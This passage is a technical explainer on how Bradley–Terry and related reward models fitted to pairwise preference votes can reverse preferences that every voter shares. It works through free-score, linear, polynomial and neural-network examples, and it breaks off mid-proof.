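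Sports rankings have the same difficulty. In Swiss-system tournaments, an example Csató (2016) gives in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, each player meets only some of the others, and those with weaker opponents can collect points more easily. Csató considers two requirements for a fair ranking. Independence of irrelevant matches means that the order of two players should not depend on matches that involve neither of them. Self-consistency means that a player with results at least as good, against opponents at least as strong, should not rank lower. Ranking by total wins meets both requirements in a round-robin tournament, but Csató proved that no method can meet both when some players may never meet.

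The balance equation makes the Bradley–Terry fit self-consistent, so the fit cannot also satisfy independence. Votes between two other responses can therefore determine whether a or b scores higher.

### A unanimous preference reversed

Suppose three voters rank four responses, from best to worst, as follows:

- a, b, d, c
- d, c, a, b
- c, a, b, d

All three prefer a to b. Now suppose the developers ask every voter about only three of the six pairs.

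| Pair | Votes | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| b against d | 2 to 1 | r_b − r_d = log 2 |
| d against c | 2 to 1 | r_d − r_c = log 2 |
| c against a | 2 to 1 | r_c − r_a = log 2 |

The three pairs form a chain, so fitting can set each score gap separately and match the vote on each pair exactly. The scores rank the options b, d, c, a, and b scores 3·log 2 (about 2.08) higher than a. This gap predicts that eight out of nine voters prefer b to a, although none of them do. Optimizing a language model against these scores with β = 1 would multiply the probability of b relative to a by eight.

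If the same voters judge all six pairs, a has 6 wins, c has 5, d has 4 and b has 3. The fitted order is a, c, d, b, the exact reverse of the order fitted when some pairs were not compared.

The error does not show up in the loss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus an average of the misfit on each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. A pair that nobody compares therefore has zero weight. In the chain, the misfit is zero on all three compared pairs, so a developer who tested the reward model on new votes about those pairs would find its predictions perfectly accurate.

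More voters would not help either. Three million people split equally among the same three rankings would produce the same gap of 2.08, whereas ordinary sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, explain that missing pairs do no lasting harm when the Bradley–Terry model generated the votes. For a fixed set of responses, the fitted scores approach the true ones as long as chains of comparisons connect all the responses and the number of votes on each compared pair keeps growing.

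Missing pairs make the estimates less precise. Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each pair is a wire that conducts in proportion to its votes. The uncertainty about the score gap between two responses depends on the resistance between them. Between a and b, the chain has six times the resistance of a complete set of comparisons, so it needs roughly six times as many voters to estimate the gap equally well.

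That reasoning assumes that the gaps can be added together. If people favor b over d, d over c and c over a by two to one each, the model predicts that they would favor b over a by eight to one. This inference is sensible for one person's noisy judgments of quality, but it fails for the three voters because a different pair of them forms the majority in each comparison.

Having the three voters also compare a with b would correct the error here. Their three extra votes would put a above b by 1.07 and reverse the whole order, even though two pairs would still never be compared.

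Even when every voter compares a pair directly and makes the same choice, the fit can rank the pair the other way. Suppose there are four near-identical versions of c and four of d, and every voter ranks the versions of each next to one another. The voters compare b with each version of d, each version of d with one version of c, and each version of c with a. They also compare a with b, and all three choose a. The fit still places b above a, by 0.29, because the four indirect routes favor b and together outweigh the direct vote. Hollender and Kraiczy use two forms of unanimity. The basic form covers only comparisons that are recorded for every voter, while the broader form also covers comparisons that are absent from the data. The original chain does not violate the basic form, because nobody voted on a and b, but the example with near-copies does.

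### Why a theorem on Pareto efficiency does not rule this out

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that free scores satisfy a form of Pareto efficiency whatever the pattern of comparisons. This doesn't contradict the chain example, because their condition concerns the recorded votes. Writing #{x ≻ y} for the number of times x beat y in the dataset, they require a to score at least as high as b if

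#{a ≻ b} > #{b ≻ a},

and if, for every other response x,

#{a ≻ x} > #{b ≻ x} and #{x ≻ a} < #{x ≻ b}.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a meets this condition but has a lower score than b. Because a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every opponent, the higher score fits a's record better than b's. Swapping the two scores would therefore improve the fit, so the original scores could not have been the best fit. The argument works for any model in which the chance of winning rises strictly with the score gap, including Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces Bradley–Terry's logistic distribution with a normal one.

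In the chain, every voter prefers a to b, but a does not dominate b in the data. The dataset contains no votes between a and b, so the first inequality would be 0 > 0, which is false. Response b also has two recorded wins over d, while a has none.

Noothigattu and colleagues connect their condition to unanimity by arguing that if every voter values a more than b, the pooled data will satisfy the condition with high probability as comparisons accumulate. This is reasonable if voters keep comparing all the pairs at similar rates, but not if they keep comparing the same three pairs.

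The theorem's condition can fail even when the right order is obvious. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper gave an example in which a beats b many times and loses to it once. Against a third response, a wins 99 of 100 votes and b wins 10,000 of 100,000. Response a should score higher, but the theorem does not cover the case because b has more wins against the third response. With complete comparisons, a tie can also violate the condition's strict inequalities and so exclude a unanimous preference. All five voters in the earlier profile prefer b to c, for example, but b and c each beat a twice. The swap argument still works with such ties, so this gap is harmless.

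Noothigattu and colleagues regard a second positive theorem, on monotonicity, as their main result. An extra vote for a over b never lowers a's score relative to any other response, and never raises b's. This holds for incomplete data too, if the best scores are unique before and after the vote. Asking the three voters about a and b was therefore certain to help a, but the theorem did not guarantee that a would overtake b. It also doesn't guarantee that responses outside the compared pair keep their order. In one of the paper's simulated datasets, adding votes for b over c made a and d trade places.

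Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that these fits can violate two other requirements. For Bradley–Terry, the two failures have different origins.

The first is pairwise majority consistency. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats b and c by 3–2 each and b beats c by 10–1, but the fit places b above a by 0.32. The five-voter profile showed that the aggregation rule alone can cause this failure. Noothigattu and colleagues also drew random vote shares for three alternatives whose majorities form a ranking, and found that Bradley–Terry violated that ranking 16.6% of the time. Ranking by total wins, with equal weight on every pair, violates it in exactly one in six cases.

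The other requirement is separability, which says that if fits to two datasets both place a above c, a fit to the combined data should too. The example uses these votes:

| Pair | First dataset | Second dataset | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 12 to 8 |
| c against b | 100 to 1 | none | 100 to 1 |
| b against a | none | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

In each dataset alone, a scores above c by log(3/2), or 0.41. In the combined data, c scores above a by about 3.9, because c's huge win over b and b's huge win over a outweigh a's narrow direct win over c.

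This reversal requires missing pairs. If both datasets had complete comparisons of the same responses, each response's wins would add up when the datasets were combined, and a response that led in both would still lead. Noothigattu and colleagues call the fit's behavior in the example "perfectly sensible", and it's hard to see what else a method that accounts for opponents' strength should do. Csató (2017) proved in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* that every self-consistent method sometimes violates even a weaker version of separability, which applies only when the players have played the same number of matches in both tournaments. Developers who pool preference data from several sources therefore can't assume that a conclusion supported by each source will hold in the combined data.

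### When unequal sampling is harmless

The same problem can occur when every pair is compared but some are compared more often than others. Suppose the three voters in the chain example answer all six questions, but answer each of the three chain questions five times and each of the others once. Response b still scores 0.14 higher than a.

Unanimity can also hold when pairs get different numbers of votes. It holds if each response i has a positive weight w_i and the number of votes on each pair (i, j) is proportional to w_i·w_j. This happens, on average, when developers draw the two responses in a pair independently from the same source, such as a language model. The weight w_i is then the chance of drawing response i.

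To see why products work, let p_ij be the share of voters who prefer i to j. The balance equation for response i becomes

Σ_(j≠i) w_i·w_j·σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_(j≠i) w_i·w_j·p_ij.

The factor w_i appears in every term and cancels. Adding the imaginary match of each response against itself, with p_ii = 1/2, gives

Σ_j w_j·p_ij = G(r_i), where G(t) = Σ_j w_j·σ(t − r_j).

All responses again share one increasing function, so their scores rank them in the same order as a weighted Borda score, in which a win over a frequently drawn opponent counts for more. Halpern and colleagues state the total-wins theorem in this general form. If every voter prefers x to y, x does at least as well as y against every third response. The direct votes and the imaginary matches give x a further lead of (w_x + w_y)/2, so x scores higher whatever the weights are.

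When voters disagree, the weights can decide the outcome. In the five-voter profile, a scores higher than b exactly when w_a + w_b is greater than 4·w_c. With equal weights, b comes first, but if the source produces c less than half as often as either a or b, a comes first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

Developers lose the guarantee if they choose the two responses jointly, for example by pairing the best of several candidates with the worst. Independent draws also matter for how well the final language model serves its users. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied the ratio of the best average utility a model could give its users to the average it gives after RLHF, with a limit on how far training may move it from the starting model. The worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with how decisively users choose between responses when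 the draws are independent, and it has no upper bound when they are correlated.

These results concern free scores. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy rely on a different kind of balance, in the directions of the feature differences between compared responses.

### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicates unintentionally change the weights, because two copies of c give comparisons against c twice the weight. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three groups of annotators, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. The table sums each response's expected vote shares against every response, counting its share against itself as one half.

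| Response | Before copying c | After adding one exact copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Although nobody's opinion has changed, the extra copy moves b into first place because b wins 64% of its votes against c and a wins only 45%.

Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They then multiply each pair's term in the loss by the product of the two responses' weights. A response and its near-copy divide up roughly the same region, so together they have about as much influence as the original had alone. In one example, three responses sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy reduces that response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, so their combined weight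 rises only to 0.42.

This correction also preserves unanimity because the weights are products. Procaccia and colleagues multiply each response's penalty on large scores by that response's weight, so the weight cancels from the whole equation. If every response had an equal penalty instead, the weight would not cancel and the order could change.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the weighted loss on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, answers about romance received the highest average reward in the original data, but answers about art received the highest after near-copies were added. The weighted loss gave roughly the same rewards in both cases. The experiment used neural networks and compared each answer only once, so the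 effect is not limited to free scores. But Procaccia and colleagues built the dataset to expose the problem, and they say it does not show how common near-copies are in practice. Halpern and colleagues add that the correction depends on the chosen measure of similarity, so developers still have to decide which responses count as close.

### Responses to different prompts

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so a preference dataset consists of many separate pieces with no comparisons between them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, notes that a global ranking requires the comparisons to be connected. Without a connection, we could add 5 to every score for only one prompt and the loss would stay the same, because no gap between compared responses would change.

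An equal penalty on all scores would resolve the ambiguity by making the scores for each prompt average zero. This is only a convention, and it would give two terrible answers to one prompt the same average score as two excellent answers to another.

In the ideal form of reinforcement learning, the ambiguity has no effect. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every e^(β·r(y)) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The ambiguity does matter if developers compare scores between prompts, for example to keep only the training examples above a fixed score.

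A more basic problem is that the pieces are so small. A response typically appears in just one pair, so each piece contains two responses and one vote, and the gap between their free scores grows without limit. With an equal penalty, every chosen response would get the same positive score and every rejected response the same negative one, so the scores would contain no information beyond the labels.

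Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses so that each group takes part in many comparisons. Features have a similar effect without fixed groups. If annotators prefer clear explanations to unclear ones under many prompts, a feature for clarity gains weight, and that weight also applies to prompts and responses no annotator has seen.

Developers could also ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton tested this in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the conference version of their 2024 paper, using two datasets, six language models and 40,000 simulated annotations per reward model. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Those trained on comparisons across prompts picked better responses than those trained on the usual pairs, in which both responses answer the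 same prompt. The improvement was largest when the usual pairs were similar in quality, since such pairs provide little information. When the usual pairs instead matched the best of ten responses with the worst, comparisons across prompts helped less but did no evident harm.

The annotators in these experiments were other reward models, which already score all responses on one scale. People might find it much harder to compare a good poem with a good tax calculation, so the result may not carry over to human annotators.

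Without such comparisons, features can connect prompts only to the extent that they vary between responses to the same prompt. In a linear reward, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as prompt length, has the same value for both responses and cancels from every comparison, so the data cannot determine its weight, however many votes the developers collect.

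## How can a linear reward reverse a preference that everyone shares?

Shared weights let a reward model score responses that nobody has compared, but a linear reward fitted with them can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one every voter chose, even when every voter judges every pair. Free scores prevent this because the fit matches each response's total wins. With shared weights, the fit can match only certain combinations of those totals, so votes about other responses can determine which of two similar responses scores higher.

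### One equation per feature

Suppose n voters judge every pair, and the reward is linear, with weights θ_1, …, θ_d on the features φ_1, …, φ_d. We can no longer raise one score and leave the rest alone. Raising the weight θ_k changes every score in proportion to the response's k-th feature, so the gap between i and j changes in proportion to φ_k(i) − φ_k(j). At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

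Σ_(pairs i,j) [ n·σ(r_i − r_j) − w_ij ]·[ φ_k(i) − φ_k(j) ] = 0, for k = 1, …, d.

The first bracket is the prediction error on a pair, the predicted votes for i over j minus the actual votes. These errors, weighted by feature differences, must sum to zero across the whole dataset, but the unweighted errors no longer have to sum to zero for each response.

Collecting the terms that belong to each response gives a version closer to the free-score condition:

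Σ_i φ_k(i)·(predicted wins of i − actual wins of i) = 0.

If the k-th feature is 1 for responses that contain a list and 0 for the others, this equation means that the fit predicts the right total number of wins for responses with lists. It can predict too many wins for one of them if it predicts too few for another. With free scores, each feature belongs to a single response, so the sum has only one term and that response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins.

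As in the earlier proof, with complete comparisons, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins. But that proof also relied on predicted wins equaling actual wins for every response, which d equations can't ensure when there are many more responses than features. If all n voters prefer x to y, x still has at least n more actual wins than y, but the fit may predict fewer wins for x than for y.

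### Six responses and three voters

Ge and colleagues built an example in which a linear reward reverses a preference that every voter shares. It has two features and six responses, three of which are copies of the other three, shifted by a small positive amount ε. The version below corrects a slip in the published one. Two voters value responses by adding the two features, which corresponds to the direction (1, 1). The third voter dislikes the first feature and ignores the second, which corresponds to the direction (−1, 0).

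| Response | Features | Value to the two voters | Value to the third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| a′ | (2 − ε, 1) | 3 − ε | −2 + ε |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| b′ | (1 − ε, 1) | 2 − ε | −1 + ε |
| c′ | (−ε, 2ε) | ε | ε |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three voters rank the responses in the order a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All three prefer c′ to c, but the third voter disagrees with the other two on every other pair.

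We can find the fitted weights by starting with only a, b and c. Each pair splits two to one, which would give a gap of log 2, or 0.69, if we fitted that pair alone. But the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two, so the best compromise is 0.468 between a and b, 0.468 between b and c, and 0.936 between a and c. The features of a and b differ by (1, 0), so the first weight is 0.468. Those of b and c differ by (1, 1), so the two weights must sum to 0.468, which makes the second weight 0.

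Next, we add the three copies at the same positions as the originals (ε = 0). Every comparison between different positions now occurs four times. A response and its copy have the same score whatever the weights are, so their comparison adds a constant to the loss. The best weights are therefore still (0.468, 0).

Finally, move the copies by a tiny ε. The loss changes continuously, so the best weights stay close to (0.468, 0). The score of c′ relative to c is

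−ε·θ_1 + 2ε·θ_2 ≈ −0.468·ε,

which is negative. The fitted reward puts c above c′, against the preference of all three voters. With ε = 0.01, the weights are about (0.46, 0.02), and c leads by 0.004.

Free scores fitted to the same 45 votes rank this pair correctly, as the next table shows. The linear columns give the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

| Response | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the linear reward | Linear score | Free score |
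|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 9.5 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| a′ | 9 | 9.5 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| b | 8 | 7.5 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| b′ | 7 | 7.5 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| c′ | 7 | 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| c | 4 | 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The linear reward correctly predicts 11 wins for c′ and c together, but it splits them evenly instead of 7 to 4. With free scores, the difference of three wins produces a gap of 0.75. In the linear fit, that difference has almost no effect, because c′ and c have nearly the same features, so a change in the weights moves both scores by nearly the same amount. The weights come almost entirely from the disputed comparisons between the other positions, and these happen to favor c.

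The linear function class causes this failure, since the votes are complete and the same loss gives the right order with free scores. The class does contain a suitable reward, because the weights (1, 1) would rank all six responses exactly as the two voters do, with c′ above c. But those weights predict the size of the disputed votes less well than the fitted weights do.

### How large the reversal can be

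A gap of 0.004 is harmless in itself, since optimizing a language model against it with β = 1 would make c only 0.4% more likely relative to c′ than before. The example is also fragile. The reversal disappears once ε exceeds about 0.07, because the comparison between c′ and c then affects the weights enough to correct the order. Even at ε = 0.01, weights that rank the pair correctly would raise the total loss by only about 0.02, from roughly 29.4.

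Larger reversals are possible when some kinds of response are much more common than others. Suppose a, b and c each stand for a cluster of a thousand almost identical responses, and a single c′ lies far from them at (−1, 2). All three voters still prefer c′ to everything in the c cluster. But there are three million comparisons between the clusters and only three thousand that involve c′, so the weights stay near (0.468, 0). The reward then places c′ about 0.4 below c and predicts that only 40% of voters prefer it. Such lopsided data is plausible because language models often produce many variants of one answer, although real clusters would rarely line up so badly with the voters' preferences.

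### The theorem and a slip in its proof

Ge and colleagues used their construction to prove a general result, Theorem 3.1 in their paper. It covers any fit that adds up ℓ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) over all votes and chooses the linear reward with the lowest total. The fit can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency if ℓ meets two conditions:

- Its lowest value, or the limit it approaches, is below ℓ(0).
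- It is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

The logistic loss satisfies both conditions, since it equals 0.69 at zero and approaches 0 as the chosen response's lead grows. The exponential loss also satisfies both, as does the hinge loss, which stops falling once the chosen response leads by a fixed margin. The condition on ℓ(0) excludes losses that are already at their minimum when two responses tie. With such a loss, setting every weight to zero would be optimal, and every response would get the same reward.

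Developers therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing another standard loss. With free scores and complete comparisons, unanimity holds for a wide range of smooth convex losses, so the violations here also come from restricting rewards to be linear. A loss that counts disagreements is not convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But Ge and colleagues show with a separate example that choosing the realizable ranking with the fewest disagreements, a linear version of the Kemeny rule from voting theory, can also violate unanimity.

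The linear reward fitted to the six responses also violates pairwise majority consistency. The majority ranking is the one shared by two of the three voters. A linear reward can produce it, but the fitted one places c above c′. This violation is weaker evidence about the effect of features, because free scores don't reproduce the majority ranking either. They tie b′ with c′, although two of the three voters prefer b′.

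The error in the published proof involves the position of c′. Ge and colleagues put it at (−ε, δε), with δ between 0 and 1, and gave the larger group of voters the direction (1, 1). Those voters would then value c′ at −(1 − δ)·ε, which is less than they value c, so the preference for c′ would not be unanimous. Nasipuri and colleagues say in a footnote that the proof contains an incorrect parameter vector and that correcting it establishes the result. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, keeps the direction (1, 1) and points out that δ must then be greater than 1.

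Setting δ = 2, as in the table above, is enough for the logistic loss, because the second weight approaches zero and so δ hardly affects the fitted score. Some other losses may require a small δ. The theorem still holds for these if the larger group has the direction (1, K) instead, with K greater than 1/δ. Those voters put more weight on the second feature and so prefer c′, and they rank all six responses in the order required for the proof.

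### Disagreement limits the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the reversal to a limit on the size of the weights. There is no such limit when all voters have the same ranking and some linear reward reproduces it. Doubling the weights of that reward doubles every gap between responses' rewards and lowers the loss on every vote, so the total loss approaches zero as the weights grow. A reward that puts even one pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.69 on each vote about that pair, so it fits worse than the correct reward with large enough weights. With unlimited weights and full agreement, the fit must therefore approach the correct order on every pair, however similar the two responses are.

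Disagreement prevents this growth. When voters split two to one on a pair, widening the reward gap in the majority's favor lowers the loss on two votes but raises it on the third, and beyond a gap of 0.69 the total loss rises. In the six-response example, the voters disagree on comparisons in the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). If either weight were large, the gap would be large in at least one of these directions, so both weights must stay small.

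The reward has a limited number of weights to fit all the comparisons, and some comparisons influence the fit more than others. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison as a difference vector, the features of one response minus those of the other. A voter with linear preferences chooses by the direction of this vector, and so prefers c′ to c however far apart they are, but the vector's length also affects the fit. This is because a given change in the weights changes the reward gap between two distant responses much more than between two similar ones. At ε = 0.01, the difference vector between a and c is exactly 100 times as long as the one between c′ and c. The unanimous pair is also only one of fifteen, and twelve of the others compare responses from different positions.

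Halpern and colleagues give a similar explanation. The loss on each vote is lower when the model scores the preferred option higher, and it falls further as the gap between the two scores widens. Because all pairs share the same weights, widening the gap on common comparisons can put a rarer pair in the wrong order.

A smaller example from Hollender and Kraiczy isolates the effect of the limit by using only one voter, so there is no disagreement. It has three responses and requires the weights to have unit length, θ_1² + θ_2² = 1. With specific numbers filled in, the voter's direction is (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is a, c, b. The table compares weights in the voter's direction with the weights that minimize the loss.

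| Preference | Gap with the voter's direction | Loss | Gap with the best weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.04 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.74 |
| Total | | 1.68 | | 1.34 |

The best weights, about (0.998, 0.055), rank b above c, although the only voter prefers c to b. Ranking that pair correctly would gain little because b and c are so close, whereas turning the weights toward the first feature greatly widens the two gaps that involve a.

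This matters in practice because developers often limit or penalize large weights. With free scores, an equal penalty on every score still leaves the options ranked by total wins. In this example, limiting the linear reward's weights reverses a preference even though the data is complete, the voter is consistent and a linear reward within the limit could reproduce the whole ranking.

### Two principles and four responses

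Hollender and Kraiczy also show that four responses are enough instead of six, by copying only one response instead of three. The voters in this smaller example are easier to interpret because each cares about a single feature. If the voters are written principles, we can call the features helpfulness and harmlessness, with helpfulness counting for two votes and harmlessness for one.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score |
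|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p′ | δ | δ | about −2δ |
| q | 1.52 | −2.04 | about 0.52 |
| s | 1.88 | −2.75 | about 0.88 |

Here δ is a tiny positive number, so p′ is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless than p. On every other pair, the more helpful response is the less harmless one, and voters prefer it two to one.

If p and p′ shared a position and the scores were otherwise free, fitting the votes would put q about 0.52 above them and s about 0.88 above them. A linear reward can produce exactly these gaps, but only if both principles have a weight of −1, including the one that won every disputed comparison. The reward still ranks s and q first because they lose more harmlessness than they gain in helpfulness, and with negative weights this net loss raises their scores. The same weights penalize p′ for being better than p on both principles, so it scores below p.

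Weights of 0.4 and 0 would look far more sensible. They would place q 0.61 and s 0.75 above p, rank p′ above p, and raise the total loss of 11.7 by only about 0.03. This small difference in how well the reward predicts votes determines the sign of both weights. The example is therefore fragile, and the reversal occurs only when δ is below roughly 0.01, because a larger difference between p and p′ would change the weights enough to correct it.

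In this example, a good fit on the collected comparisons is weak evidence that the model will rank unanimous ones correctly, because helpfulness and harmlessness almost always move in opposite directions in the data. The votes show fairly well how to score a trade between the two, but contain very little information about how to score a response that improves on both. Hollender and Kraiczy use a more elaborate version of this construction to study polynomials and neural networks.

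### When a linear reward cannot fail

Four responses are the fewest that can produce a reversal, if the weights have no explicit limit and each voter's ranking is realizable. Three responses that do not lie on one line are safe, because a linear reward can produce the same score gaps among them as free scores. In the first example, with c at zero, the weights that give a and b the scores r_a and r_b are

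θ_1 = r_a − r_b and θ_2 = 2·r_b − r_a.

If the three responses lie on one line, only two rankings are realizable, each the reverse of the other, so any two voters agree on every pair or disagree on every pair. If all voters agree, the fit approaches their common ranking. Otherwise, they have no unanimous preference for the fit to violate.

Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward with d features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses if the responses are in general position, meaning that their features have no special alignment, such as three points on a line. The weights can then also produce any score gaps, so the fit again matches free scores. Language models describe a response with hundreds or thousands of features, and annotators rarely compare more than a handful of responses to a prompt, so a linear reward would seem to have more than enough features for any single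 prompt.

A single set of weights has to score the responses to every prompt. Four responses to a prompt have three independent score gaps, so 500 such prompts have 1,500. Nasipuri and colleagues used 768 features for 500 elections of four statements each, about half the number needed to set every gap freely. Real preference datasets contain many thousands of prompts. If a reward could fit every gap separately, nothing would make it generalize, because its weights could match each annotator's choice without capturing anything that different prompts have in common.

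### Does more data help?

Rawat simulated the six-response construction to test the effect of having a finite number of votes. He set ε to 0.01 and δ to 2, and gave 60% of the population the direction (1, 1) and 40% the direction (−1, 0). Within each run, all fifteen pairs had the same number of comparisons, which ranged from 5 to 2,000 per pair across runs. Rawat fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward in each run and repeated every setting with 30 random seeds.

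The share of runs that violated unanimity rose with the amount of data. At 2,000 comparisons per pair, the fitted reward put c above c′ and failed to reproduce the majority ranking in all 30 runs. In small samples, random variation in the weights sometimes gives c′ the higher score. With more data, the weights settle near their long-run values, which give the wrong order. This error is systematic, so extra votes do not remove it, just as more voters could not correct the reversal caused by missing pairs.

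The simulated votes were less clear-cut than the theorem assumes because Rawat added Bradley–Terry noise to the labels at a scale of 50. Both groups value c′ only 0.01 more than c. If the scale multiplies that difference, as is usual, a single label favors c′ about 62% of the time, so the labels are not unanimous even though the underlying preference is. With enough data, free scores would still rank c′ above c, because c′ wins most of its comparisons with c and does as well as c against the other responses. At this noise level they would also put all six responses in the majority's order, so the linear restriction accounts for both kinds of violation in the simulation.

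The reversal did not affect which response came first. The linear reward usually ranked a first, and so did leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, a voting-based alternative that rules out any ranking that reverses a unanimous preference. By Rawat's measure, the less satisfied group was equally badly off under both methods. The 100% rate shows that more votes on the same comparisons do not fix the reversal, but Rawat chose an example known to fail, so the rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary data has this structure.

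## Do richer function classes remove the failures?

A linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference because the same few weights have to fit every comparison. For any given set of responses, a rich enough class of functions, such as polynomials or neural networks, respects every unanimous preference when the data is complete. But if we fix the degree of the polynomials or the width of a simple neural network in advance, the best fit still reverses a unanimous preference for some sets of responses. Enlarging the class can also introduce an error on a pair that was ranked correctly before.

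### Polynomials of any fixed degree

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomial rewards of degree D can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, however large D is. A polynomial reward uses products of features as well as the features themselves. With two features x and y, a quadratic reward (D = 2) has the form

r = θ_1·x + θ_2·y + θ_3·x² + θ_4·x·y + θ_5·y².

A constant term would cancel from every comparison, so we leave it out. The example in the proof has two features, three voters and D(D + 1) + 2 responses, which makes 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10. Two voters care only about x, which we again call helpfulness, and one cares only about y, or harmlessness, so polynomials of any degree can reproduce each voter's ranking exactly. The theorem covers the logistic loss and other smooth, strictly convex losses, but not the hinge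 loss.

The proof starts from a degenerate instance where two responses, p and p′, have identical features and so must tie. Hollender and Kraiczy position the other responses so that exactly one polynomial fits the votes best. Then they move p′ slightly in a direction that all the voters like. The best polynomial barely changes, so if it decreases in that direction at p, it ranks p′ below p. Ge and colleagues used the same technique when they shifted three copies in their six-response example. The four-response example, where helpfulness and harmlessness both got negative weights, is the linear case of the new theorem.

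For a quadratic, the construction adds six responses to p and p′. Each is more helpful and less harmless than the one before, so voters prefer it to all the earlier ones by two to one. The last column of the table gives the scores that best fit these votes when p and p′ must tie but the scores are otherwise free. At each position, −x − y equals the best-fitting score, up to rounding. The first three added responses lie on one line and the other three on another.

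| Response | Helpfulness (x) | Harmlessness (y) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and p′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q1 | 1.27 | −1.54 | 0.27 |
| q2 | 1.44 | −1.89 | 0.44 |
| q3 | 1.62 | −2.24 | 0.62 |
| q4 | 2.79 | −3.58 | 0.79 |
| q5 | 2.97 | −3.94 | 0.97 |
| q6 | 3.16 | −4.31 | 1.16 |

The reward −x − y gives every response its best score, so no quadratic can fit better, and no other quadratic can fit equally well. If another did, its difference from −x − y would be a quadratic that is zero at p and at all six added responses. A quadratic that is zero at three points on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference would be a multiple of (2x + y − 1)·(2x + y − 2). That product equals 2 at p, where the difference is zero, so the difference must be zero everywhere. For degree D, the same argument uses D lines with D + 1 responses on each.

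Moving p′ to (δ, δ) makes it slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless than p. If δ is small enough, the best quadratic stays close to −x − y, so p′ scores about 2δ below p even though all three voters prefer p′. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the ranking shared by the two helpfulness voters puts p′ above p.

The extra flexibility makes no difference here, because the best quadratic is still a linear function with the wrong signs. The argument also needs only seven responses in total, not eight, because a quadratic has five coefficients and five well-placed responses can determine it as firmly as six. As in the linear case, the reversal may be tiny, since the theorem guarantees that some positive δ works for each degree, but not that it is large enough to matter.

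### Neural networks of fixed width

Hollender and Kraiczy proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. A network of width w computes

f(x, y) = β + Σ_(i=1..w) α_i·max(0, a_i·x + b_i·y + η_i).

Each term in the sum, called a ReLU unit, is zero on one side of a line and has a constant slope on the other. The reward is therefore a surface of flat panels that folds along at most w lines. For every width w of at least 2, the best-fitting network can reverse a unanimous preference when all parameters must stay within a suitable finite limit.

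Networks are harder to pin down than polynomials, because two networks can give the same scores to many responses and still slope differently between them. The construction therefore needs more responses: 27 at width 2, 66 at width 3 and 1,683 at width 10. At width 2, it works like this:

1. Hollender and Kraiczy choose a target reward that depends only on x + y. It is flat where x + y is positive, rises with slope 1 as x + y falls below zero, and rises more steeply, with slope M, after a second fold. One response sits at the origin, on the first fold. Two responses with identical features (the twins) and a group of twelve others lie on the panel with slope 1. Another twelve lie on the steeper panel. The target gives all 27 responses their best scores.

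2. Two fold lines divide the plane into at most four panels, so in any network of width 2, at least three responses from each group of twelve share a panel. Three responses that do not lie on one line determine a panel's height and slope. Every best-fitting network must therefore have the target's slope somewhere within each group.

3. A panel's slope is the sum of the slopes of the units that are active there. Except for a finite number of values of M, two units can produce both of the required slopes only if each unit depends on x + y alone. All the folds must then run parallel to the target's folds.

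4. One fold has to lie between the two groups of twelve, where the slope changes. The other fold could still fall near the twins. But a surface that leaves the nearer group with slope 1 already reaches the right score at the origin, and a fold on the way would make it miss. So every best-fitting network has the target's slope around the twins.

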